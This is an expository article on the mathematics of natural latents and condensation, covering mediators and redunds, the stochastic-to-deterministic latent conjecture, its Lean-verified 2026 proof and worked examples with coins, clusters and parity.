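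There are two reasons to expect many minds to represent natural latents explicitly. A system that must predict some observables from others through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a system that must reason reliably when it loses some inputs will tend to track the largest redund. These are plausible arguments for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but they don't prove what learners will do.

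A scientist could also use the result to choose concepts that will survive a change of theory. Suppose an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains all the interactions between them with different latents. Then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. We want this kind of relationship between Newtonian gravity and general relativity.

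### Slow variables in a Markov chain

Natural latents handle finite distances and times better than the Telephone theorem did. Let X1 be the initial state of a Markov chain and X2 the state T steps later. Suppose one component of the state is almost certain to survive all T steps, while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. Either state alone is enough to determine the surviving component, and the two states are approximately independent given its value, so it is an approximate natural latent.

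The earlier two-bit chain, with one perfectly copied bit and one that flips 10% of the time, illustrates this. If we use only the copied bit as the latent, the redundancy error is zero and the mediation error is the information the noisy bit still carries, which is negligible after ten steps.

The harder case was a bit that flips with probability 0.1%, which the Telephone theorem puts in the same class as the fast one. Now the answer depends on T:

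| Steps | Error if the latent includes the slow bit's initial value | Error if the latent omits the slow bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 120 | 0.49 bits | 0.51 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

The slow bit belongs in the abstraction over ten steps but not over a thousand, which matches how we would normally talk about such a system. Around 120 steps, though, including the bit and leaving it out are both poor choices. The definition works well when fast and slow changes happen on very different timescales, but it doesn't give a clear choice at timescales in between.

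### When do natural latents exist?

An exact natural latent exists for observables X1 and X2 if and only if they satisfy a deterministic constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and are independent given the constraint's value. The redundancy condition implies the constraint, and the mediation condition implies the independence. Conversely, the value of any such constraint is a natural latent.

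*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* uses flowers as an example. The tulips are red and less than a metre tall, and the sunflowers are yellow and generally over a metre and a half. We can tell the species from either the colour or the height, and within each species the colour and height are independent. This makes the species a natural latent between colour and height. It is natural only relative to these data, so if someone painted all the tulips blue, the latent would have to change.

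Information theorists studied the two conditions before Wentworth and Lorell. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two people can extract and be certain to agree on if one sees only X1 and the other sees only X2. We can find the answer by drawing a dot for every value of X1 and every value of X2, and connecting two dots if their values can occur together. A redund must be the same at both ends of a connection, so it is constant across each connected cluster. The largest redund is therefore the label of the cluster. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) explains that it exists for every pair of variables and is unique up to relabelling. It is a natural latent if X1 and X2 are also independent within each cluster.

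In most cases, though, all the dots belong to one cluster, and the largest redund is a constant. *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) calls the notion rather restrictive for this reason. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) uses an example to show that it is fragile. If X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a perfect copy of it, they share exactly 1 bit, and both people can extract it. If a random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but every combination of values becomes possible, so the extractable information falls to zero.

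This is why the theory needs errors measured in bits. Exact natural latents are rare, but approximate ones can survive a little noise. In the example with 1% noise, X1 is still a very good approximate natural latent because it is an exact mediator and X2 leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it.

More noise is a bigger problem. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked how small an exact mediator can be, measured by how much information it carries about the observables. It usually has to carry more information about them than they share with each other. The two copies of a coin toss S, each wrong 10% of the time, share 0.32 bits, but the smallest exact mediator, S itself, carries 0.74 bits about them.

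*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) turns this surplus into a limit on redundancy. For any latent L and any two observables,

I(L;X2|X1) + I(L;X1|X2) = I(L;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|L).

The left-hand side adds up the information each observable gives about L once the other is known. The redundancy errors H(L|X1) and H(L|X2) are at least as large as these two terms, so the right-hand side is a lower limit on the sum of the errors. For an exact mediator, the last term is zero. In the coin example, the redundancy errors of any exact mediator must therefore add up to at least 0.74 − 0.32 = 0.42 bits, which is more than the information the copies share. A version of this rule for exact mediators appeared as a lemma in the cryptography paper *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014).

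For two noisy measurements with a joint Gaussian distribution and correlation ρ, the lower limit for exact mediators is log2(1+ρ) bits. This rises towards 1 bit, or half a bit per measurement, as the measurements get closer to identical, but drops to zero if they are exactly identical. We can do better by leaving some dependence unexplained, but *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* finds that for nearly identical measurements, the larger of the two kinds of error can't fall below about 0.2 bits.

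How serious this loss is depends on how much information the observables share. At ρ = 0.999 they share about 4.5 bits, so losing 0.2 bits may not matter much. Wentworth and Lorell say that two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent. But if every bias is equally likely, the two flips share only 0.08 bits, so even a constant, which captures none of that information, counts as a natural latent to within 0.08 bits.

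Carol's coin shows the trade-off. Her two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits of information. The table gives approximate errors for some latents she could compute from the first batch.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 bits | 0 |
| The median | 2.9 bits | 0.06 bits |
| The proportion of heads, to the nearest tenth below | 1.0 bits | 0.4 bits |
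| The exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 bits |

A finer summary explains more of the dependence but is harder to recover from the other batch. The coin's exact bias is the extreme case. It is an exact mediator, but its redundancy error is infinite, because specifying a real number takes infinitely many bits and no finite batch contains that many.

Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless list the bias of a die rolled many times as an approximate natural latent. They reason that two long runs of rolls give nearly the same estimate. This seems right, but it requires a different measure of redundancy. We can ask how much a second run would tell us about the bias, rather than how uncertain we are after the first. A second run of the same length doubles the data and halves the variance of our estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the runs are. Half a bit is small when the runs share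 many bits. The same calculation should apply to the temperature of a gas. Stochastic natural latents use this more lenient measure, but give a weaker guarantee. The original definition fits concepts with a few well-separated values, such as species, better than it fits quantities that vary continuously.

### More than two observables

When every observable reveals the redund on its own, adding more observables doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof needs only two of them, and any two will do. But one roll of a die gives very little information about its bias. For 1,000 separate rolls, we have to use a weaker form of redundancy, in which we can recover the latent from any 999 of the rolls.

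The proof then has to go through the observables one at a time, and each one adds its own redundancy error. With 1,000 rolls, even tiny errors can add up to a useless bound. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping the observables. If we treat the first 500 rolls as X1 and the last 500 as X2, we count only two redundancy errors. Each is somewhat larger than before, because 500 rolls give a less precise estimate than 999, but the total is usually much smaller.

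Grouping can also create a redund where there was none. We can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, but we can tell from a piece of tissue large enough to contain DNA. Some information never becomes redundant this way, such as a parity that we can work out only from all the pieces together.

### How demanding are the assumptions?

Alice and Bob have to agree on one way to divide the world into X1 and X2, but they may disagree about any number of other observables. Agreeing is easy for two people who look at the same two chunks of gas. It's harder inside a neural network, where there may be no obvious pieces, and a different division can produce a different natural latent or none at all.

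Some familiar categories have no natural latent even with a sensible division into observables. Suppose each observable is one tree in a forest of firs and acacias. Two firs have more in common with each other than either has with an acacia. A latent that we could recover from any tree would have to leave out what is specific to firs, so it couldn't make the firs independent of one another. "Tree" therefore isn't a natural latent over all the trees, though "fir" might be one over the firs. In such cases, Alice can learn from Wentworth and Lorell's theorems only that her concept isn't guaranteed to translate.

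Bob's latent must also explain all the dependence between the observables, at least in his own model. Any dependence it leaves unexplained adds to his mediation error, which weakens the bound. If his latent is constant, for example, it explains nothing, so his mediation error is I(X1;X2), and the theorem allows Alice's concept to be missing from his model entirely. To apply the theorem to a network, researchers would have to find a set of activations that makes two observables nearly independent when conditioned on. They can't assume such a set exists just because the network predicts well.

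The assumption that Alice and Bob make identical predictions is the most troublesome, because two real agents never do. Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that the theorem can fail badly when the predictions are only nearly identical. Let X1 and X2 be the input and output of a communication channel, each a million bits long. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, so that X2 = X1. Bob is almost certain that it's broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion.

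The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. X1 is a natural latent for Alice and has a million bits of information, while a constant is a natural latent for Bob. Both latents satisfy their conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's can't be a function of Bob's. By making the channel longer, we can make the difference in information between the latents as large as we like without increasing the divergence between their predictions.

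A reader could reasonably object that these two agents don't really agree. One thinks the channel works, the other thinks it doesn't, and a single use of it would almost certainly show which is right. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is still a very large disagreement. The example rules out a general bound based on KL divergence alone, but it doesn't show that people and networks trained on similar data would differ in this way.

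One of several repairs Wentworth and Lorell suggest is to construct the latent by redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the observables, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits, on average, on what any given value of the latent implies. Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound for this construction, though it grows with the number of observables and they call it mediocre. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) takes another approach, showing that if a latent stays approximately natural over a weighted mixture of several models as the weights change, it is approximately natural for each model separately. Alice could use this to look for concepts that are approximately natural under both her own model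 and her best guess at Bob's, but she would first need that guess.

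## Does the guarantee survive when a concept can only be estimated?

Wentworth and Lorell's translation guarantee covers concepts that someone could work out from either observable alone. The exact bias of Carol's coin can't be worked out this way, but two people who each flip the coin a million times will get almost the same estimate. The theory should presumably cover concepts that are this close to being shared.

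Wentworth and Lorell's earlier definition is more lenient. A stochastic natural latent L is a mediator about which either observable reveals nearly everything that the two together reveal. Three quantities have to be small:

I(X1;X2|L), I(L;X2|X1) and I(L;X1|X2).

The first quantity is the mediation error. The second is the information X2 adds about L once X1 is known, and the third is the same with the observables swapped. L may still be uncertain when both observables are known. The strict definition, that of a deterministic natural latent, replaces the last two quantities with H(L|X1) and H(L|X2). Learning X2 can't remove more uncertainty about L than remains after learning X1, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one.

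### The exact bias and the rounded bias

After n flips, for large n, Carol's beliefs about the bias p follow roughly a normal distribution with variance σ² = p(1−p)/n. The entropy of a normal distribution is ½ log2(2πeσ²). Another n flips halve the variance, so if L is the exact bias,

I(L;X2|X1) ≈ ½ log2(2πeσ²) − ½ log2(2πeσ²/2) = ½ bit.

The number of flips has cancelled out. The exact bias has no mediation error, so its three errors add up to 1 bit.

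Carol could instead ask only which tenth the bias lies in: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. The table compares the two latents when every bias is equally likely at the start.

| Flips in each batch | Information the batches share | What the second batch adds about the exact bias | Uncertainty about the tenth after one batch | Dependence the tenth leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.31 bits | 1.0 bits |
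| 100,000 | 7.2 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.03 bits | 3.9 bits |
| 10,000,000 | 10.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.003 bits | 7.2 bits |

With enough flips, either batch almost always determines the bias to the nearest tenth. But the batches then also agree on many further digits, which rounding to the nearest tenth discards. So Carol has to round more finely as the number of flips grows. If she rounds the proportion of heads in the first batch to steps about five times as wide as the typical error of her estimate, the three strict errors add up to about 1.25 bits for any large n. This is only slightly worse than the 1 bit for the exact bias under the lenient definition. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the same idea when it counts a die's bias as deterministic "to reasonable precision".

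### What the weaker definition guarantees

Suppose Alice's latent A is stochastic, and Bob uses some mediator B. Their models are connected only through the observables, so A and B are independent given X1 and X2. We can adapt the earlier proof about mediators and redunds to bound what the observables still reveal about A once we know B:

I(A;X1,X2|B) ≤ I(X1;X2|B) + I(A;X1|X2) + I(A;X2|X1).

The limit is Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors. If Alice's concept is the exact bias and Bob's latent is an exact mediator, the limit is 1 bit, whereas two batches of 1,000 flips together provide about 4.9 bits of information about the bias. So Bob's latent has to capture most of that information.

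But this doesn't bound H(A|B), Bob's remaining uncertainty about A. Alice could attach the result of a private die roll to her latent. The roll is independent of the observables, so none of the three errors changes, but Bob can't know the result. He can only sample a value for A from the right distribution given B. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls Alice's latent a stochastic function of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell built their earlier paper on this stochastic version, and later complained of the "ugly and confusing caveat" it attached to every result.

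### The 2025 conjecture and its proof

Researchers hoped to have both the general definition and the strong guarantee. This is easy in the exact case, because a stochastic natural latent with no error is a deterministic one, possibly with irrelevant noise attached, and we can drop the noise.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent with small errors exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors at most a few times larger. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. In August they closed the bounty with a proof of their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists".

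One reader of that post suggested the example of a bathroom, where the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. If you know the mirror is foggy, you learn little more about the temperature from your skin, though you still don't know its exact value. The deterministic version would be whether the temperature is below the point where the mirror fogs. Another reader noticed that this works only if goose pimples start at about the same temperature as the fog.

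In the first stage of the proof, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the latent L with a copy L′ drawn at random from P(L|X2). In the bathroom example, this means looking only at the mirror and drawing a temperature from the distribution it implies. Since L′ depends only on X2, I(L′;X1|X2) is exactly zero. In the second stage, they considered latents of this kind that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other latent has a smaller error of one sort without a larger error of another. They found that if two values of such a latent can occur with the same observation, both values imply the same distribution over one of the observables. Merging the two values therefore increases none of the errors, and after enough merging the latent is a function of the observables.

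The first stage needed a guarantee that redrawing the latent keeps the error in its other redundancy condition small. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which Wentworth and Lorell had also posted that August, contained the lemma that if both redundancy errors of L are at most ε, then I(L′;X2|X1) is at most 9ε.

Their argument for the lemma began with a trick. They replaced L by a variable that equals L with a small probability and is otherwise blank, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor. It therefore seemed enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors. For tiny errors they approximated the KL divergence by

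D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)²,

which behaves like an ordinary squared distance. The route from one end of the problem to the other had three steps, each at most √(ε/2) long by this measure, and squaring the total gives the factor of 9.

### The counterexample

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty. When the proof appeared, they decided to work through it and improve the bound. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, as *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes.

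The approximation is valid when the ratio of Q to P is close to 1 for every outcome. The shrinking trick makes P and Q smaller together, so it doesn't change their ratio. Suppose P assigns an outcome the probability z, Q assigns it z/100, and there is one other outcome. As z goes to zero, the true and approximate divergences both go to zero, but the true one stays about 2.2 times as large. That factor grows without limit as the ratio of Q to P for the first outcome gets smaller.

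Besides the flaw in the proof, Gillen and Harwood had a counterexample, which showed that the lemma itself is false. In a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen reported a distribution for which the error after redrawing was more than 10 times the larger of the original errors. He and Harwood soon found a family of distributions in which the ratio goes to infinity, so the lemma would still be false with any larger number in place of 9. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical searches and attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen had at first thought the same, and spent a day looking for the bug in his code.

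Wentworth and Lorell thought there was an over 80% chance that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". They added a notice to the August proof saying that one of its steps was invalid and that they couldn't repair it.

The flaw did not affect the two theorems in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (September 2025), because they concern deterministic natural latents from the start and their proofs use neither the lemma nor the conjecture. But Wentworth and Lorell lost their reason for thinking that the strict definition was as general as the lenient one. Without the conjecture, there might have been concepts like the exact bias with no deterministic counterpart nearly as good.

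### Partial repairs

The counterexamples broke the lemma, but not the conjecture that depended on it. Wentworth and Lorell first proved a replacement for part of the lemma, with some help from a language model. Let P be the true distribution, P1 the distribution after redrawing the latent from X1 alone, P2 the same for X2, and P12 the result of doing one and then the other. Then

D(P‖P12) ≤ D(P‖P1) + D(P‖P2).

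The proof uses the fact that averaging two distributions in the same way can only bring them closer together. The result bounds how far two redraws can move the distribution from where it started, but the conjecture needed a bound on a different quantity, the errors of the redrawn latent.

Harwood and Gillen worked on the conjecture directly. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood pointed out that two crude kinds of deterministic latent are always available: a constant, and a copy of one of the observables. By choosing the best option, we can always keep the error down to

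min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

In the family of distributions that Gillen tested numerically, the best deterministic latent was nearly always one of these two, and its total error never seemed to exceed about twice that of the best stochastic latent. The two noisy copies of a coin toss S fit this pattern. A constant has a total error of 0.32 bits, lower than the 0.42 bits for S itself.

A stochastic latent can beat these crude options by an arbitrarily large factor, as Carol's coin shows. With 1,000 flips per batch, the better crude option has an error of 3.9 bits, and this grows without limit as she adds flips, while the exact bias stays at a total of 1 bit. This rules out the proof Harwood hoped for, which would have settled the conjecture by showing that the factor is bounded. Anyone proving the conjecture in general has to find intermediate latents such as the rounded bias.

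### The 2026 proof

On 11 August 2026, Lorell posted a new proof in *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. He had spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem says that there is a constant C such that, for any X1 and X2 with finitely many possible values and any latent L, some function G of the observables satisfies

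I(X1;X2|G) + H(G|X1) + H(G|X2) ≤ C · [I(X1;X2|L) + I(L;X2|X1) + I(L;X1|X2)].

The same C works however many values the observables have, and Lorell proved that C = 1771 is large enough. The failed proof would have given a factor of 9.

Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose, saying it was "not suitable for even impolite human company". We can be fairly sure that the theorem is true, but there is no readable account of why. A comment written by the AI model Claude Opus 5 lists some tools from a later version of the proof, including Hölder's inequality and maximal correlation, the highest possible correlation between a function of X1 and a function of X2. The proof also doesn't show how to construct G. Lorell said he wanted a simpler and more constructive proof.

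One reader worried that an AI might have proved something subtly different from what Lorell intended. Another had written the conjecture in Lean by hand before the post appeared, and could derive that handwritten version from Lorell's proof with a little extra code. They also ran the proof through a checker designed to withstand deliberate cheating. This is good evidence because it doesn't require anyone to trust what an AI says about its own proof. People still have to check that the definitions at the top mean what they should, and at least two readers did.

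By late August, contributors had reported Lean proofs that lowered C to 698 and then to 96. Another contributor reported that C must be at least 1.948, so Lorell's estimate of about 1.838, from numerical tests, was slightly too low. He may still be right that the true value is close to 2.

The size of C matters a great deal in practice. For the exact bias of Carol's coin, the total on the right is 1 bit, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. With 1,000 flips per batch, a constant latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits. The guarantee would improve on a constant only if each batch had more than 10^58 flips. With C = 2, the theorem would guarantee a total error of at most 2 bits, which is better than a constant even at 1,000 flips.

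One of the contributors would also have preferred a theorem that holds the mediation error fixed and bounds only the redundancy errors, instead of adding the errors together. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to this version, which we can state with the two noisy copies of a coin toss. Suppose the latent reveals X1 with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 99% of the 0.32 bits that the copies share, and its redundancy errors total 0.007 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of the full 0.32 bits, which is slightly too large, and every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.68 bits, about a hundred times as much. The failure is narrow, because a constant qualifies if we allow a slightly larger mediation error. It arises because only a stochastic latent can choose at random between revealing X1 and being blank.

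The contributor accepted the counterexample and started on a weaker version. Someone has also used GPT-5.6 to write a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. The proof covers both the case where each observable must reveal the latent on its own and the case where all but one of them together must do so.

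## How can many overlapping concepts be defined at once?

A natural latent is a single variable, and no single natural latent covered all the trees in the forest of firs and acacias. The obvious remedy is to use several: one for what all the trees share, one for the firs and one for the acacias. Concepts can also overlap without one containing the other. In a table of exam marks, each student's ability affects one row and each question's difficulty affects one column, and any row and column share one mark.

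Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) gives a way to score any system of latents like these, and proves that two systems that score well on the same observables must approximately correspond.

### One latent for every set of observables

Condensation has a latent Y_A for every non-empty set A of observables, and the label A lists the observables that Y_A bears on. Three observables therefore have seven possible latents, though most are usually constants that we can ignore. The only requirement is that each observable must be a function of the latents whose labels include it.

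In a review of the theory called *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If both notebooks explained differential equations, the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a visitor with questions about both subjects. It's better to move that material to a third notebook with both tags.

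Ordinary compression aims to make the whole store as short as possible, so you may have to unpack all of it to answer any question. Demski points out that the shortest encoding of some data can be an incomprehensible mess. Condensation instead rewards a store that lets you answer a question from a small part of its contents.

Eisenstat's conditioned score measures how much you have to read to answer a question about a set Q of observables:

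score(Q) = Σ H(Y_A | all Y_B whose label B strictly contains A).

The sum runs over every label A that has at least one member in Q. The score uses conditional entropies because anyone who fetches Y_A also fetches the latents with larger labels that contain A, and can use them to help decode Y_A.

The score can't be lower than H(X_Q), the entropy of the observables in question, because the fetched latents determine them. *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* (2026) splits the excess into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

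score(Q) − H(X_Q) = D + H(Y_Q | X_Q).

Y_Q is all the fetched latents together. D is the KL divergence between their true distribution and a Bayes net in which each latent's parents are the latents whose labels strictly contain its own. So we use extra bits if latents repeat one another's information in a way this graph doesn't capture, or if they contain information that the observables in Q don't.

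Jan Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works through a small example. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each either "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and either "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The example has four bits in total, one for the topic and one for each word choice. The table shows how many bits we have to read under different filing systems.

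| Filing system | About word 1 | About words 1 and 2 | About all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one compressed block | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic labelled with words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Topic labelled with all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lower bound | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third system has the right concept under the wrong label, so word 1 needs its own copy of the topic. Both copies count against the system whenever we ask about word 1 together with another word. Storing the words separately is perfect if we only ever ask about one word at a time. The theory therefore depends on people asking several questions at once, and Demski finds this assumption hard to justify except by its results.

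### Four clusters in 36 points

*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives a richer example with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. The cluster centres within each group are fairly close together. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals.

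An autoregressive model, which predicts each point from all the earlier ones, describes the joint distribution of these data well. The first point helps predict all the later ones, so its latent has all 36 points in its label, the second point's latent has the last 35, and so on. Answering a question about the first point takes only one latent, so the score is perfect. But to answer a question about the last point, we have to read all 36 latents, so the score is far above the entropy of one point.

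Another option is to draw a single random vector as the only latent and let a neural network turn it into all 36 points, as many image generators do. The score is good for questions about the whole dataset but very poor for questions about one or two points.

The hierarchical model has a latent for the common shape, labelled with all 36 points. It also has a latent for the centre of each group and each cluster, labelled with the points in that group or cluster, and a latent for each point's remaining noise. If we ask about a point, we read only the latents for the shape, its group's centre, its cluster's centre and its own noise. Gillen and Chiang find that this model has a much better score for most sets of points.

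The score still isn't perfect. D is zero because the latents in the hierarchical model fit the graph, but one point isn't enough to determine the exact centre or shape of its cluster. The excess is the remaining uncertainty about these latents, which is the same difficulty that Carol's coin caused for natural latents. Condensation therefore works best when a few observations are enough to estimate each relevant latent precisely.

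### How far do two good condensations agree?

A condensation is perfect if its score equals the lower bound for every set Q. Eisenstat proved that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- Each latent is a function of every single observable in its label.
- The latents satisfy the Bayes net in which each latent's parents are those with strictly larger labels containing its own.

He also proved that if Y and Z are perfect condensations of the same observables, then for any label A, the latents in Y whose labels contain A, including Y_A itself, together determine the corresponding latents in Z, and vice versa.

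We can derive this from the theorem that every mediator determines every redund. Suppose A contains just X1 and X2:

1. Every latent in Y whose label contains both observables is a function of X1 and also of X2. Together, these latents are a redund.
2. In Z, the graph makes X1 and X2 independent given the latents whose labels contain both. Those latents are a mediator.
3. The mediator determines the redund, so Z's collection determines Y's. The same argument works with Y and Z swapped.

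For larger labels, we can add one observable at a time and repeat the argument. If A contains only X1, Z's collection determines X1, and X1 determines Y's collection.

Two people's individual latents don't have to match. In the example with three words, one person might store whether word 1 is the first or second word for its topic. Another might store the same bit for animals but flip it for tools. These two bits are statistically independent, so neither helps predict the other. But anyone who also knows the topic can convert one into the other. A researcher who compared features one at a time would find no relationship, although both people have organised the data perfectly.

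Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would prefer a theory in which agents share concepts without there being a universally correct set. As Demski notes, the mathematics doesn't yet reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, up to relabelling of this kind.

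Real condensations will be imperfect, and Eisenstat has a more general theorem for them. It bounds how uncertain we remain about Y_A when we try to recover it from whichever of Z's latents we choose. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) explains that the bound has two sources of error. The first is leaving out a latent Z_B when the observables outside B don't reveal Y_A nearly completely. The second is any dependence between latents that violates the graph. In practice, we'd usually include some latents beyond those whose labels contain A, to catch information that ended up in neighbouring concepts.

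The bound is informative only if we can find reasonable latents that make both errors small. Eisenstat has therefore proposed a property called almost perfect condensation. It requires that there are not too many latents, that they approximately satisfy the graph, and that we can nearly recover each latent from any sufficiently large group of the observables in its label. This is much less demanding than requiring that we can recover the latent from each of those observables alone.

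Eisenstat's example has a large set of biased dice, drawn at random from a bag, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice. One sum reveals little about either die. But if each die contributes to many sums, we can work out its bias from a large enough group of them, and the biases qualify as latents. Eisenstat calls the example rather artificial and would like more natural ones.

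If two almost perfect condensations also have labels that differ by enough observables, their latents should match one to one. Without that separation, a few latents in one condensation should determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat describes these results informally, without proof. *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* connects these results to the original theory by showing that low scores imply the graph and recovery conditions. The converse requires a stronger recovery condition.

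Separation fails when concepts come in every size. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall shape and another a branch. We can work out the overall shape without looking at a tiny branch, but we may need to see a large one, and then it's unclear which information belongs to which latent.

A random walk is a simple example of this problem. Two people could each summarise the walk by its position at one middle time, then at a middle time within each half, and so on, but choose slightly different times. Their latents wouldn't match one to one, though each person could estimate any of the other's positions fairly confidently from a few of their own. Eisenstat doesn't know whether this is the best correspondence we can expect, or how far it extends to more complicated systems.

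### Natural latents inside a condensation

Gillen and Chiang proved in March 2026 that we can convert natural latents into condensations and, under some conditions, back. To turn a natural latent into a condensation, we label it with all the observables, store each observable under its own label, and leave everything else empty. If the natural latent's mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε, every score of the condensation is within 2ε of its lower bound, because each error adds at most ε.

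Conversely, an approximate condensation gives a natural latent for any group of observables, in the weaker sense that Wentworth and Lorell use for many rolls of a die. This natural latent is the collection of all latents in the condensation that bear on more than one member of the group. The remaining latents are private to individual observables, so the collection is approximately a mediator. It's also approximately recoverable from all but one of the observables in the group.

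We may not be able to recover the collection from each observable alone. If the group is the whole forest, the collection includes the latents for firs and acacias, and we can't learn what acacias are like from a fir. We get the stronger kind of natural latent when nearly all the information that the group shares is in latents whose labels include the entire group. This would hold for the firs if they didn't divide further into families or clusters. One condensation can therefore contain many natural latents, each for a different group of observables.

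The theorem that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other is then a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. However, for perfect condensations to agree under the general theorem, both agents must have organised their latents well. In Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee, only Alice's latent must be natural, and Bob can use any mediator.

### Parity, and information that only combinations reveal

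Suppose X1 and X2 are the results of two fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and X3 is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The number of 1s is always even, so the parity of the three bits is fixed. Any two of these bits are independent, but together they determine the third.

There is no exact natural latent here. A redund has to be a function of X1 and also of X2, and two independent bits have no function in common except a constant. A constant isn't a mediator, because the bits are not independent as a group. Under the weaker definition, which lets us compute the redund from all but one of the bits, the full data count as a natural latent, but they don't simplify anything. We could also group X1 and X2 into one observable. X3 is then a natural latent between that pair and X3 itself, but if we had grouped the bits differently, the natural latent would have been X1 or X2.

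Condensation does no better. The lower bound is 1 bit for a question about one observable and 2 bits for a question about two or all three. If we store the three bits separately, we read 3 bits to answer a question about all three, which is one more than the bound. If we instead store two of the bits in a block that every question reads, we read 2 bits to answer a question about one observable, which is also one too many. A better system reads X1 for any question that involves the first or third observable, and X2 for any question that involves the second or third. Every question then meets the lower bound except a question about X3 alone, which still needs one extra bit.

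No other choice of latents can avoid this loss. Write s1 for the score of a question about X1, s12 for one about X1 and X2, and so on. For any condensation of three observables,

s1 + s2 + s3 − s12 − s13 − s23 + s123 = H(Y_123),

because every latent with a smaller label cancels out. If the condensation were perfect, each score would equal the corresponding entropy, and the left-hand side would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −1. But H(Y_123) is an entropy and can't be negative. The excesses on the four questions about a single bit or all three must therefore add up to at least 1 bit, whichever latents we use.

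The same combination of entropies is called the interaction information. Demski says that perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, because this quantity can be negative. Positive values are easier to interpret. If X1, X2 and X3 were copies of one fair coin toss, the interaction information would be +1, and we could label a 1-bit latent with all three.

Partial information decomposition is an attempt to separate these cases more carefully. *Claims of Emergence in AI Should Be Grounded in Information Decomposition* (2026) explains its basic terms. Suppose X1 and X2 both tell us something about a target T. Their information is redundant if either source provides it alone, unique if only one of them does, and synergistic if we can get it only by combining them. With R, U1, U2 and S for the amounts, we have

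I(X1;T) = R + U1,

I(X2;T) = R + U2,

I(X1,X2;T) = R + U1 + U2 + S.

In the parity example with X3 as the target, the first two quantities are zero and the third is 1 bit, so all the information is synergistic. With three copies of a coin toss, it is all redundant. In general, though, there are four unknowns and only three equations. Interaction information equals R − S, so it can be zero even when redundancy and synergy are both large.

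Researchers have proposed many definitions of redundancy to supply the missing equation, and *The Mathematical Landscape of Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) reviews these definitions and their properties. With three or more sources, the decomposition also has to distinguish many kinds of redundancy and synergy. The number of terms grows so quickly that *Claims of Emergence in AI* calls the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables.

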